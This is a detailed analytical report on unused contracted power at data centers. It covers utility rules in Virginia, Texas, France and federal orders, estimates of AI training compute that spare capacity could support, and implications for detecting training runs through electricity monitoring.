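A data center that peaks at half of its contracted capacity can usually draw more power without a new request, because the utility has already agreed to supply the full amount. But the utility based its agreement on a study of how the load would behave, and a new kind of computing can change that behavior even if the site stays well below its contracted maximum. In Virginia, Dominion's rules include a switch to AI processing as an example of a change that a large site may have to report.

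### What a connection agreement fixes

Dominion Energy's *Facility Interconnection Requirements* (2026) list what a customer must supply before connecting to the company's transmission lines. The request form covers the voltage and the site's maximum demand in megawatts and megavars. Megavars measure reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and a customer's equipment without doing useful work but still uses line capacity. Dominion limits reactive power by requiring a power factor, the ratio of useful power to the total flow, of at least 0.95. At that ratio, a site drawing 100 MW uses about 105 MVA of line capacity.

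Data centers and other large electronic loads over 50 MW also have to give Dominion their expected load profile, the makeup of the load, details of the backup power system, and a description of how the site will reconnect after a grid disturbance. Dominion uses this information in computer models to check that the site won't disturb the voltage or cut out during a brief grid fault. The 50 MW threshold is based on the customer's expected long-term demand, so the rules apply from the start to a campus that opens at 10 MW and plans to reach 200 MW.

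Customers submit the information twice, first for the equipment they plan to install and then for what they have installed. If the two differ enough to affect reliability, Dominion can delay the connection or require the site to reduce its load temporarily.

The agreement limits how much power a site takes from the grid, so a data center with a 100 MW contract and 30 MW of its own generation could run 130 MW of equipment. Dominion doesn't allow such a site to draw the extra 30 MW from the grid if its generators stop, so the operator would have to cut its power use by that amount at once.

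Many contracts also include a ramp schedule, in which the contracted capacity rises in steps as the site fills. In that case, the unused power available today is the current step minus the site's peak demand.

### Changes that require a filing in Virginia

A customer that wants to exceed its contracted maximum must submit a new request, which usually requires a new study. National reliability standards also apply to some changes below the maximum. In 2022, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between US states, approved the current versions of two of these standards. FERC (2022) says they improve on the older versions by ensuring that grid companies' connection rules and studies cover changes to existing facilities that affect reliability.

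The standards leave the definition of a "qualified change" to the regional planner, which in Virginia is PJM. Dominion then requires a written request if a customer expects a qualified change to do any of the following:

- lead to a modification of Dominion's own equipment
- affect how Dominion's equipment operates
- change the site's primary type of load in a way that could alter the load's characteristics, for example from general data processing to AI processing or cryptocurrency mining

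The last condition appears only in the rules for large electronic loads. It depends on the kind of computing rather than the amount of power, so it can apply to a site that uses only half of its contracted power.

Dominion's wording leaves much open to interpretation. A cloud data center that replaces all its servers with GPUs has clearly changed its primary type of load, even if it draws no more power than before. If it keeps its servers and adds a smaller training cluster in an empty hall, its main load is still general data processing. Dominion also doesn't distinguish training from inference, so a site that switches from inference to training is still doing AI processing, although its power draw may become much less steady, according to Patel and colleagues' measurements.

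Other parts of the rules may cover that case. Dominion requires large electronic loads to minimize power swings that could set off oscillations across the grid. The frequencies it lists include 0.01 to 2 hertz, or swings that repeat every half second to every 100 seconds. The pauses in a training run can fall within that range. Customers must supply an expected load profile that shows such variations and comply with the rules for as long as they are connected. If a site contributes significantly to harmful oscillations, Dominion can temporarily disconnect it or require it to install extra equipment.

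For a site with a contract for 100 MW and a peak of 50 MW, the rules seem to work out as follows.

| Change at the site | New capacity request | Report on the type of load |
|---|---|---|
| Existing servers get busier and the peak rises to 70 MW | No | No |
| GPUs replace most of the cloud servers and the peak stays at 50 MW | No | Yes, if the load's characteristics could change |
| A 30 MW training cluster joins 50 MW of cloud servers | No | Unclear, because the primary type of load stays the same |
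| The peak is due to rise to 110 MW | Yes | Depends on the new equipment |

In the third row, the operator could run the training under its existing contract without requesting capacity, but it might still have to submit a technical filing if the cluster affected the operation of Dominion's equipment.

### Texas: Senate Bill 6 and Batch Zero

Texas passed Senate Bill 6, a law on large loads, after a surge in requests. Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) cites an ERCOT estimate that demand would grow by 130 to 150 GW by 2030, on a grid whose 2024 peak was 86 GW. The law directs the state's Public Utility Commission to write connection rules for large customers. It took effect on June 20, 2025, according to Balch & Bingham's *Texas SB 6 Overhauls Rules for Large Energy Loads in ERCOT* (2025).

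*Senate Bill 6 Positions Texas to Better Manage Large Electrical Loads*, an analysis by the law firm Foley & Lardner, describes those customers as ones requesting a connection of more than 75 MW at a single site, unless the commission lowers the threshold. That definition depends on a request. Suppose a data center has approval for 300 MW and peaks at 150 MW. Its owner could add a 100 MW training cluster without requesting a new connection, because the site would stay within its approval. An owner building the same cluster on an empty plot would have to go through the whole process.

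That process has become long and demanding. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* lists what the utility AEP Texas asks of new customers:

- proof that they can pay, and money up front for construction
- a fee for ERCOT's study
- proof that they control the site
- disclosure of their planned power sources and of any overlapping requests

ERCOT then studies the qualifying projects together. The Public Utility Commission approved the first of these joint studies, Batch Zero, in June 2026 for loads of 75 MW and above. Previously, each project had its own study, which could become outdated when another project applied nearby.

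On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott ordered ERCOT and the commission to verify data center projects before letting them advance. The checks cover ownership, public incentives, power and water needs, on-site generation, cooling technology and effects on the community. A project that fails the state's requirements could lose its chance to connect. ERCOT missed its August 7 deadline for sorting the Batch Zero projects, and the commission approved a revised schedule on August 20. ERCOT planned to send utilities provisional classifications by August 31 and allow time for disputes before making the classifications final.

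ERCOT expects to finish the Batch Zero transmission plan in fall 2027 and start the next batch around June 2027. A developer who misses Batch Zero has to wait until at least mid-2027 for a study to begin, and a study doesn't guarantee capacity. In April 2026, customers had applied for 445.8 GW through 2033. They had yet to submit studies to ERCOT for 321 GW of that, and only 22 GW had met the planning requirements. An existing approval with unused capacity is valuable because its owner can avoid this queue.

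Data Center Frontier describes Abbott's order as applying to projects seeking a grid connection. The order doesn't appear to require an audit of operating sites that start to use more of their approved power.

A pending ERCOT rule, PGRR144, would come closer to doing so by requiring ERCOT to review material changes to a facility that could affect how it rides through a brief voltage dip. ERCOT worries that many data centers would disconnect together during such a dip, because their equipment switches to backup power to protect the computers. In June, it reported that four groups of large loads could drop more than 3.2 GW in a single disturbance.

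The Texas proposal and Dominion's rule would therefore apply to different events. In Texas, new power supplies or backup systems for a GPU cluster could count as a material change. Switching the same GPUs from inference to training probably wouldn't, because the facility itself would be unchanged.

### How Dominion will charge for unused capacity

Rules can let an operator use all of its contracted capacity, and prices can encourage it to. The *Final Order* (2025) of the Virginia State Corporation Commission, the state's utility regulator, approved GS-5, a new rate schedule for Dominion's largest customers. Starting January 1, 2027, it applies to sites with a measured or contracted demand of at least 25 MW and a load factor of at least 75%. A site that draws half its contracted power around the clock easily meets the load factor requirement.

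A demand charge is a monthly fee for each kilowatt of a customer's peak draw, separate from the charge for the energy it uses. GS-5 sets a floor under three of these charges:

Billed demand = the larger of measured demand and (minimum share × contracted demand)

Customers must pay for at least 85% of their contracted capacity for distribution and transmission, and at least 60% for generation. A customer that contracts for 100 MW but peaks at 50 MW therefore pays for 85 MW of distribution, 85 MW of transmission and 60 MW of generation.

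The commission's order gives the percentages but not the dollar rates. The table therefore estimates the cost roughly, using the 2025 rates in Dominion Energy's *Schedule GS-4* (2024), which covers large customers, for a site that receives power at less than 69 kilovolts.

| Monthly charge | Rate per kW | Billed on 50 MW | Billed with GS-5 minimums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution | $1.575 for the first 5 MW, then $1.203 | $62,010 | $104,115 |
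| Transmission | $2.371 | $118,550 | $201,535 |
| Generation | $8.769 | $438,450 | $526,140 |
| Total | | $619,010 | $831,790 |

The minimums raise these charges by about a third, or $213,000 a month. The comparison leaves out energy, fuel and various surcharges. It somewhat overstates the change because the older schedule already has a minimum for many newer customers, who pay for distribution on at least 70% of the capacity of the transformer that serves them.

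The minimums also make it cheaper to add load. If the customer raises its peak from 50 to 60 MW, none of the three charges changes. From 60 to 85 MW, only the generation charge rises, so each extra kilowatt costs $8.77 a month instead of the full $12.34 that applies above 85 MW. The total monthly charge per megawatt in use falls from about $16,600 at a 50 MW peak to $12,400 at 85 MW.

This is an incentive to use the capacity, but a weak one for AI training. At roughly 1.8 kW per GPU, the figure for Meta's 150 MW site, 50 MW would power almost 28,000 GPUs. An operator won't buy that many chips just to avoid wasting $213,000 a month. The discount matters more to an operator that already has the chips and is deciding where to put them.

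The other terms of GS-5 are more likely to change how much capacity customers book. A new customer signs for 14 years and provides collateral of $1.5 million per megawatt, or $150 million for 100 MW. Strong credit can reduce that by up to 70%, to $45 million, and Dominion releases a fourteenth of the collateral each year. A customer that leaves early owes the minimum charges for the rest of the term. With ten years left, that would be about $100 million at the rates in the table.

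GS-5 also gives new sites less time to fill. The ramp can last at most four years and must rise by at least 20% each year. By Blackwell's figures, colocation sites usually take five to seven years to fill. A 100 MW site that filled evenly over six years would be at 67 MW when a four-year ramp ended, and its operator would then pay for 85 MW of transmission while looking for more tenants.

### Giving capacity back

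The contract length and collateral requirements apply only to customers that start service and sign an agreement from January 2027 onward, but the minimum charges also apply to some earlier customers. The commission exempted customers that Dominion already served before 2016, and it waived the generation minimum for some that buy from other suppliers. Those exemptions imply that most large customers that joined between 2016 and 2026 will pay the minimums too.

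Before GS-5 takes effect, these existing customers can lower their contracted demand once without a penalty. A company that has booked 100 MW and never expects to need more than 60 MW has good reason to do so, but one that plans to install GPUs in 2027 would want to keep the full amount. Their choices should therefore help distinguish surplus capacity from capacity they are holding for later, which is impossible from meter readings alone.

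Dominion has to track these reductions and send the regulator's staff an annual report of the total. The regulator hasn't decided whether the report will be confidential. If it is public, it would be among the best evidence of how much of their unused capacity Virginia customers are willing to give up.

Later reductions will take longer because each needs three years' notice. A GS-5 customer can give up 20% of its contract at no cost, and another 30% if a different customer takes it over. Filling existing capacity is therefore much faster than waiting for another customer to release some.

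In Great Britain, National Grid's agreement fixes capacity for only 12 months. Network companies there charge large business customers daily for each unit of agreed capacity, whether or not they use it. The low readings from English data centers show that these charges don't guarantee full use. Where a new connection takes years, paying for idle capacity may cost less than losing it.

Britain has also tried to free capacity held by projects waiting to connect. In November 2023, the energy regulator Ofgem announced rules that let the grid operator remove projects from the queue if they miss their construction milestones. The rules don't take capacity away from a data center that is already connected but uses only a fifth of what it booked.

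### The federal orders of June 2026

On June 18, 2026, FERC opened six proceedings on how large loads connect to the grid, one for each regional operator under its authority. Each operator has to justify its existing rules or change them. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that FERC did not adopt one national set of rules. ERCOT is not among the six because FERC doesn't regulate most of the Texas grid.

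The orders grew out of an October 2025 letter in which Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC for a national rule on loads of 20 MW or more. Wright's proposal included standard studies, deposits, proof of readiness and penalties for withdrawing, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*. American Action Forum's *FERC Data Center Orders Accelerate Grid Connection* estimates that a full rule would have taken two to five years. The orders set deadlines of 30 and 60 days, but new rules will take longer to come into force.

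These proceedings mainly concern loads not yet connected to the grid, so they affect unused capacity at existing sites only indirectly. If operators could connect a 100 MW cluster within months, developers would have less reason to reserve power years ahead or to search for spare megawatts in older buildings.

FERC issued a separate order the same day on data centers that share a power plant's grid connection in PJM's region. In its order on large loads, FERC (2026) again defines such "co-located load" as a customer physically connected on the plant's side of the point where the plant meets the grid. FERC accepted some terms for three new transmission services for these customers but told PJM to revise its rules again, as Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (2026) explains.

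Co-location can make a data center's power use harder to measure. If a 500 MW plant supplies a 200 MW data center directly, a meter at the grid connection shows 300 MW flowing out. A change in that reading could come from either the plant or the data center. Dominion avoids the problem by requiring separate meters for generation and load.

### Utilization thresholds in France

The draft French tax rules that Rahkonen discusses would reward fuller use by a different measure, IT power utilization, with a threshold of 55%. The decisions they reward depend on how the rules define the computing equipment's potential maximum power.

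Suppose a data center's computers draw an average of 36 MW. The planners have allotted 80 MW to computing, the equipment's nameplate ratings total 90 MW, and the manufacturers' power calculators give 64 MW. The operator then adds a training cluster to an empty hall. The cluster's nameplate ratings total 10 MW, the calculators give 9 MW, and its average draw is 8 MW.

| Definition of the maximum | Utilization before | Utilization after |
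|---|---|---|
| Nameplate power | 36 / 90 = 40% | 44 / 100 = 44% |
| Manufacturers' calculators | 36 / 64 = 56% | 44 / 73 = 60% |
| Capacity allotted by planners | 36 / 80 = 45% | 44 / 80 = 55% |

If the maximum means allotted capacity, the site fails without the new cluster and passes with it. If it means nameplate power, the site fails either way, and it could improve its score just as well by removing idle servers, which would save electricity but leave even more of the grid contract unused. If it means the manufacturers' figure, the site passes even without the cluster.

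A rule meant to fill existing grid connections would ideally use contracted capacity as the maximum, as GS-5 does. To reduce waste in servers, a rule would compare their power draw with their own ratings. The French draft could serve either purpose, depending on how it defines the maximum.

An EU-wide threshold would require the same choice, and tenants' reluctance to share capacity data would make it harder to enforce.

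### What the utility records anyway

An operator that fills its existing capacity may not need to file anything, but the utility still meters the extra power. Dominion's older schedule bases its demand charges on the highest average draw in any 30 minutes of the month. The distribution charge also takes into account peaks from the previous 11 months. If a site's peak rises from 50 to 80 MW, the increase appears in the first month's readings and can affect its bills for almost a year.

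Bills will become a less reliable guide to power draw under GS-5. If a customer with a 100 MW contract raises its peak from 40 to 60 MW, its billed demand stays at 85 MW for distribution and transmission and 60 MW for generation. The energy charge would still rise, but the demand charges would not, so an auditor would need meter readings to identify the new peak.

The same problem could distort regional statistics. Billed demand from Dominion's data center customers was 44% of their contracted capacity in 2024. If Dominion includes the new minimums in its 2027 figure, the percentage could jump even if data centers draw no more power.

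Large sites also have to keep more detailed records. Dominion's rules for electronic loads over 50 MW require power quality meters that continuously record power draw, its fluctuations and brief disturbances, with synchronized timestamps. The customer must place the meters so that they measure only the data center and keep working if a fault switches the site to a backup feed. The customer must also store the data for at least 90 days. After that, an investigator might have only the billing records, which average out changes shorter than half an hour.

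None of these meters record what the computers are doing. The best information on that may be in the connection file, which contains the load type and expected power profile that the customer gave Dominion. For an older site, the file may describe servers the owner planned to install years ago. Whether the owner has to update it when GPUs arrive depends on the wording of the reporting rules.

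## How much training compute the unused power could supply

With 10 MW of unused power, an operator could run about 5,000 GB200 GPUs. In 100 days, those GPUs could complete a training run slightly larger than the one that produced Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. This is an arithmetic estimate, and changing one input can halve or double it.

### From megawatts to training compute

The estimate takes two steps:

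Chips = usable power / power per chip

Training compute = chips × peak speed × compute utilization × time

**Power per chip.** Meta's cluster has about 1.8 kW of electrical power for computing equipment per GB200, including the GPU's share of the network, storage and ordinary servers. Cooling and electrical losses add to that. Vercellino and colleagues put computing equipment at up to 90% of a site's total load, and Meta's planners used the same proportion when they allotted 2.7 MW of each 3 MW switchboard to computing. Dividing 1.8 kW by 0.9 gives about 2 kW per GB200 at the utility meter.

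NVIDIA lists a peak speed of 360 × 10¹⁵ operations a second for a rack of 72 GB200s working with 16-bit numbers, or 5 × 10¹⁵ per GPU. The GPU reaches that speed only if it can skip half the numbers in a calculation because they are zeros. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, gives a figure of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ per GPU without this shortcut, and that figure is the appropriate one for ordinary training.

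**Compute utilization.** *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a paper on NVIDIA's training software, reports a speed of 1.048 × 10¹⁵ operations a second per GPU when training DeepSeek-V3, a large openly available language model, on 256 GB200s. That is 42% of the GB200's 16-bit peak, which rounds to 40%. The test used 8-bit numbers for much of the arithmetic, and the 8-bit peak is twice as high, so the same speed is only 21% of the 8-bit peak. Multiplying the 8-bit peak by 40% would therefore give about twice the speed that the test achieved.

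*Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days to train. A 100-day run lasts 8.64 million seconds.

On these inputs, one GB200 contributes:

2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 8.64 × 10⁶ = 8.64 × 10²¹ FLOP

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 11,600 GPUs and 23 MW. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 58,000 GPUs and 116 MW.

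The 2 kW is the peak power an operator would have to set aside for each GPU, not its average draw.

### Checking the estimate against Grok 4

Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, has estimated the electricity behind Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI trained on H100 GPUs. Its calculation starts from 246 million H100-hours, meaning the number of GPUs multiplied by the hours they ran, and then works through the power:

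1. Each H100 draws up to 700 watts.
2. Multiplying by 2.03 accounts for the other hardware, such as network switches.
3. Multiplying by 1.2 accounts for cooling and power conversion, which brings the peak to about 1.7 kW per GPU.
4. Average draw during training is about three-quarters of the peak, or 1.3 kW.

The total comes to about 310 gigawatt-hours.

Completing 246 million H100-hours in 100 days would take 102,500 GPUs. At 1.7 kW each, they would need about 175 MW of capacity, compared with 116 MW for a GB200 run of the same size. The GB200 figure is lower, as expected, because a GB200 does more arithmetic per watt.

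Epoch AI estimates Grok 4's training compute at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Dividing that by the run's H100-hours implies that each H100 averaged 565 trillion operations a second. The Megatron Core paper measured 368 trillion on H100s. At that slower speed, the same run would have needed about 270 MW. In Meta's planning figures for its 150 MW site, a GB200 cluster is 1.9 times as fast as an H100 cluster with the same power. That falls between the ratios of 1.5 and 2.3 implied by the two H100 speeds.

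The 2 kW estimate therefore seems about the right size, but the check can't establish it more precisely. Epoch AI warns that its Grok 4 figures rest largely on vague public statements from xAI.

### Published estimates for the largest training runs

Few companies disclose how much compute they use for training. Epoch AI has listed 33 models that it estimates took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Where it can, it calculates this from parameter count and dataset size, or from the number of chips and the length of the run. For other models, it infers compute from scores on standard tests. When it tried that method on models with known training compute, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

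The table converts some of these estimates into GB200s and megawatts using the inputs above. It shows what a run of each size would need on GB200s over 100 days, not what the companies used.

| Model | Estimated training compute | Epoch AI's confidence | GB200s | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Low precision | 2,400 | 5 MW |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | High precision | 4,400 | 9 MW |
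| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Low precision | 7,400 | 15 MW |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 17,400 | 35 MW |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | High precision | 53,200 | 106 MW |
| Grok 4 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | Significant uncertainty | 58,000 | 116 MW |

On current hardware, a training run the size of GPT-4's would fit on two of Meta's 60 main switchboards, but one the size of Grok 4's would need more power than an entire 100 MW contract supplies.

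In September 2026, Epoch AI still named Grok 4's training run as the largest known, but larger ones may exist. Its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP includes none from 2026, and closed models released this year may have no public estimate. Some older entries also lack an estimate. For example, Epoch AI couldn't estimate the training compute of OpenAI's o1 and o3 from their test scores, because these models do extra computing when they answer a question, which raises their scores without more training.

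Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. At that rate, a run one year after Grok 4 would use 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP and need about 290,000 GB200s and 580 MW. No one has publicly confirmed a run that large, and growth may not have been so steady. OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, although Epoch AI thinks that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total, including experiments. The estimates in the table cover only the final run, so an operator would need more compute than that to develop a model from scratch.

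### What 10%, 20% and 50% headroom would supply

Usable headroom here means a site's contracted capacity minus its peak draw and any stranded or reserved capacity. The table applies the same inputs to contracts of 100 MW and 1 GW.

| Contracted capacity | Usable headroom | Power | GB200s | Training compute in 100 days | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 10% | 10 MW | 5,000 | 4.3 × 10²⁵ | Slightly above Llama 3.1 405B |
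| 100 MW | 20% | 20 MW | 10,000 | 8.6 × 10²⁵ | Above GPT-4.5 |
| 100 MW | 50% | 50 MW | 25,000 | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | Above Claude Opus 4 |
| 1 GW | 10% | 100 MW | 50,000 | 4.3 × 10²⁶ | Slightly below Grok-3 |
| 1 GW | 20% | 200 MW | 100,000 | 8.6 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 times Grok 4 |
| 1 GW | 50% | 500 MW | 250,000 | 2.2 × 10²⁷ | 4.3 times Grok 4 |

Ten percent is a high estimate of the unused power at a site full of training GPUs. The training clusters that Patel and colleagues measured left 3% of their provisioned power unused at peak. Meta's planners left an average of about 5% of each main switchboard's rating unallocated, and some of that is stranded.

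The evidence for 20% comes mainly from inference clusters, which left 21% of their power unused at peak. A mixed fleet of ordinary servers may leave a similar share or more unused, since the machines in Google's 2007 data center peaked 28% below their combined maximum. But all these figures compare power draw with limits inside the building. Applying them to a grid contract assumes that the contract is no larger than the equipment's capacity, and that the operator hasn't already used the spare power for extra racks.

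The 50% case matches the meter readings from Texas, where data centers peaked at 49.8% of their approved power, and is close to the figures from Virginia. Many of those sites were still waiting for servers. The unused half of the contracted power is available for training only if the owner fills the remaining space with training GPUs instead of what it had planned to install. The older Texas sites leveled off at an average of 40% to 50% of their approved power, which suggests that some of the unused power stays unused.

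Few sites have 1 GW of power capacity. One of the largest, the data center that Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1.1 GW, according to Epoch AI. The 1 GW rows therefore apply better to a company's combined contracts than to a typical site. Ten sites with 10 MW of headroom each could supply a total of 4.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but as ten separate training runs of 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP each. To do a single run near the size of Grok-3's, the operator would have to spread the training across all ten sites and synchronize them over long-distance links.

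### How much the inputs matter

The next table starts from 10 MW and changes one input at a time.

| Change | Training compute from 10 MW |
|---|---|
| None | 4.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Compute utilization of 20% | 2.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Compute utilization of 50% | 5.4 × 10²⁵ |
| A run of 30 days | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| A run of 270 days | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 1.8 kW per GPU | 4.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 2.2 kW per GPU | 3.9 × 10²⁵ |
| H100s at 1.7 kW and 368 trillion operations a second | 1.9 × 10²⁵ |

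The power per GPU affects the estimate least. The 2.2 kW figure is the full rating of all 60 switchboards at Meta's site (3 MW each, 180 MW in total) divided by 83,000 GPUs. The 1.8 kW figure leaves out cooling, so it is a lower limit for a cluster like Meta's.

Utilization is harder to estimate. The 42% in the Megatron Core paper comes from a carefully tuned test on 256 GPUs, and a run on tens of thousands of GPUs loses time to hardware faults and to communication between distant racks. The 20% in the table is an illustrative low case. Utilization that low would cut the training compute from a given amount of power by about half, or about double the power needed for a run of a given size.

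Training duration has the largest effect because power limits only how fast a cluster can work, so a longer run can do more computation. With 10 MW, an operator would reach 10²⁶ FLOP after about 230 days. According to Epoch AI, training time for frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, so 100 days may already be too short for a large run in 2026.

Epoch AI also estimates that training runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, with an uncertainty range of 6 to 14 months. Chips and training methods keep improving, so a developer that commits to a long run misses out on better ones. The estimate is for companies competing at the frontier. An operator that cares more about avoiding a new grid request than about finishing quickly might accept a longer run.

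The scenario table is reliable only to an order of magnitude, because several inputs could be wrong at once. At 20% utilization and 2.2 kW per GPU, 10 MW supplies 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. At 50% utilization and 1.8 kW per GPU, it supplies 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 270 days, about eight times as much.

### Fitting the racks into a real building

A data center's headroom is spread across many switchboards, and each rack's power draw has to fit within the headroom on one of them. The calculation so far instead treats headroom as a single block that an operator can divide freely among GPUs.

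Meta's 60 main switchboards have an average of 160 kW free, which adds up to 9.6 MW. At 2 kW per GPU, that would be enough for 4,800 GB200s and 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The rack budgets that Ardestani and colleagues report suggest a lower number:

- A rack of 36 GPUs has a budget of 49.2 kW, so 160 kW has room for three racks.
- Each rack also needs about 5.6 kW for its share of the network and 1.6 kW for the equipment that cools its liquid. The total is 56.3 kW, which leaves room for only two.

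Meta connects its GB200 racks in pairs, with 72 GPUs in each pair. Adding one pair to every switchboard would give the site 4,320 more GPUs, enough for 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days.

About eight of the 60 switchboards have less than 50 kW free, which isn't enough for even one rack with its network and cooling. More than half have at least 160 kW free, enough for a pair of racks. If 30 of those each powered a pair, the site would gain 2,160 GPUs and 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is slightly less than GPT-4 needed and under half of what the simple division gave. Switchboards with much more than 160 kW free could power additional pairs, so the real number is probably somewhat higher.

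It could also be lower. Ardestani and colleagues compare each switchboard's 3 MW rating with the combined budgets of its racks. They don't say whether they also subtracted the 300 kW planners had set aside for cooling the building. If they didn't, the cooling system may need some or all of the 160 kW on hot days.

### Chips, cooling, space and network links

An operator with plenty of power can still run short of something else a new cluster needs.

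Across a whole region, chips may run out before unused power does. The Texas data centers had approval for 2,805 MW and peaked at 1,397 MW, which leaves 1,408 MW, or about half, unused. At 2 kW each, about 704,000 GB200s would use it all. By Meta's estimate, a GB200 trains 2.4 times as fast as an H100, so these GPUs would equal about 1.7 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives almost the same figure, 1.74 million, for all the chips that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

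Adding AI training capacity is also expensive. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the New Carlisle data center at $35 billion, or about $32 million per megawatt. At that rate, 10 MW would cost about $320 million. A site with spare power would pay less because it already has some of the electrical equipment and perhaps the building, but it would still have to buy the GPUs.

Many older halls lack the liquid cooling that GB200s need, which limits where operators can install those GPUs. If a hall can't remove the extra heat, the GPUs slow down to avoid overheating, and the operator gets less computing than the power would allow.

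Floor space is tighter in an air-cooled building like Meta's, where each computer rack needs two cooling racks beside it. At 36 GPUs per rack, 5,000 GPUs fill 139 computer racks and need 278 cooling racks. A hall designed for ordinary servers may have enough power for the cluster but not enough room for all 417 racks. A building with its own liquid supply would need far fewer racks.

The new GPUs can join an existing cluster for a large training run only if the upper layers of its network have free switch ports. If none are free, the GPUs can still train a model, but only as a smaller, separate cluster. A shortage of ports helped keep Meta's cluster smaller than its power allowed. Each GB200 in that cluster exchanges data with the others at 800 gigabits a second through three layers of switches. At Meta's ratio of switches to GPUs, 5,000 GPUs would need about 400 switches.

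The tightest limit determines how many GPUs a site can add to its cluster. Suppose a site has spare power for 10,000 GPUs, cooling for 8,000, floor space for 6,000 and network ports for 3,000. It can add 3,000 GPUs to its existing cluster. It could install another 3,000 as a separate cluster if it bought more switches.

### Chips that change task

An operator can train a model without any unused power by switching chips over from other work, which is the main weakness in using unused power to estimate how much training a site could do. The operator can use the same GPUs, racks and grid contract to answer users' questions one day and train a model the next. Meta's cluster can do either, and its planners designed the power supply for pretraining because that is the most demanding use.

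Far more chips could switch to training than most headroom could power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's chips used 1.9 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 GW a year earlier. Epoch AI interprets these figures as the peak draw of the computing equipment, excluding cooling (*AI Chip Users Documentation*). About half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to research and development, and the rest went to serving users.

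By Epoch AI's figures, a run the size of Grok 4's would occupy about 102,500 H100s for 100 days. That is 6% of OpenAI's estimated total, or 12% of the half that served users, so OpenAI could have done such a run without installing more racks. Doing the same run on new GB200s would have required 116 MW of usable headroom.

Most of the world's AI chips belong to organizations other than the leading AI developers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. If OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents were 10% to 15% of the total, the world had about 12 to 17 million H100-equivalents. A training run the size of Grok 4's would use less than 1% of them for 100 days, although no single owner could use them all.

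Lee similarly calculates that by December 2025, Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Atlanta could have completed about 70 training runs the size of GPT-4's in the time the original run took. Lee assumes that every chip on the site would be training, so the figure is the site's total training capacity, whether or not any of its power is unused.

### How added load and reassigned chips interact

Unused power limits how much load an operator can add. Total training capacity can be higher because it also includes the training that installed chips could do if they stopped their current work. The capacity from these two sources can't always be added together.

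Consider a site with a 100 MW contract and 50,000 GB200s that serve users. Planners have allotted 2 kW to each GPU, so the whole 100 MW is spoken for, but the site peaks at only 79 MW, like the inference clusters that Patel and colleagues measured. The operator has two ways to train a model:

| Choice | GPUs in training | Site's peak draw | Training compute in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep serving users and add GPUs in 20 MW of headroom | 10,000 | 99 MW | 8.6 × 10²⁵ |
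| Move all the existing GPUs to training | 50,000 | 97 MW | 4.3 × 10²⁶ |

Switching the 50,000 existing GPUs to training supplies five times as much training compute as adding 10,000 GPUs. It also uses nearly all the unused power, because GPUs in a training run reach peak power at the same time. An operator that had already used that power to add 10,000 GPUs couldn't then switch all 60,000 to training at full power.

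How much the power draw changes depends on what the chips were doing before. Here the peak rises by 18 MW, which a utility meter would record. If the GPUs had been running large training experiments, they might already have peaked close to 97 MW, and switching them to one long run would barely raise the peak.

Unlike using headroom, reassigning chips stops the work they were doing. A company that takes GPUs away from its users loses revenue or has to limit access. Taking them from researchers can hurt the next model. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, as saying that developers need such experiments to make sure their methods work before they commit to a long run. A company could pause these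 experiments for a while, but that would make a large run less worthwhile.

The objection is also weak for sites with few AI chips. A hall of ordinary cloud servers can't switch to a large training run, because its processors are far too slow. If the owner can get GPUs and cool them, unused power is the main limit on how much training the site could support. Such a hall is also likely to have more headroom than an AI site.

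Headroom is therefore the better measure for older, mixed data centers, where training would require new equipment and raise peak power use. For a site already full of GPUs, the number and type of installed chips are a much better guide to what it could train. A purpose-built AI campus with only 3% of its power unused could still run a far larger training job than a half-empty cloud data center with the same grid contract.

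## What unused power means for detecting training runs by electricity

An observer who watches only requests for new grid connections will miss a training cluster that fits within a site's contracted capacity. The utility's meter will still record the extra power, but a rise in demand can have many causes.

### What the proposals would measure

Researchers have proposed using electricity data to find undeclared data centers and to check what known ones are doing. Unused power matters mostly for known sites, because a utility already knows where each site with a grid contract is and how much power it may draw.

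*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements or for ways to verify them. Five include power monitoring as a way to find hidden sites. An investigator would need the utility's cooperation to search its records for large, almost constant loads.

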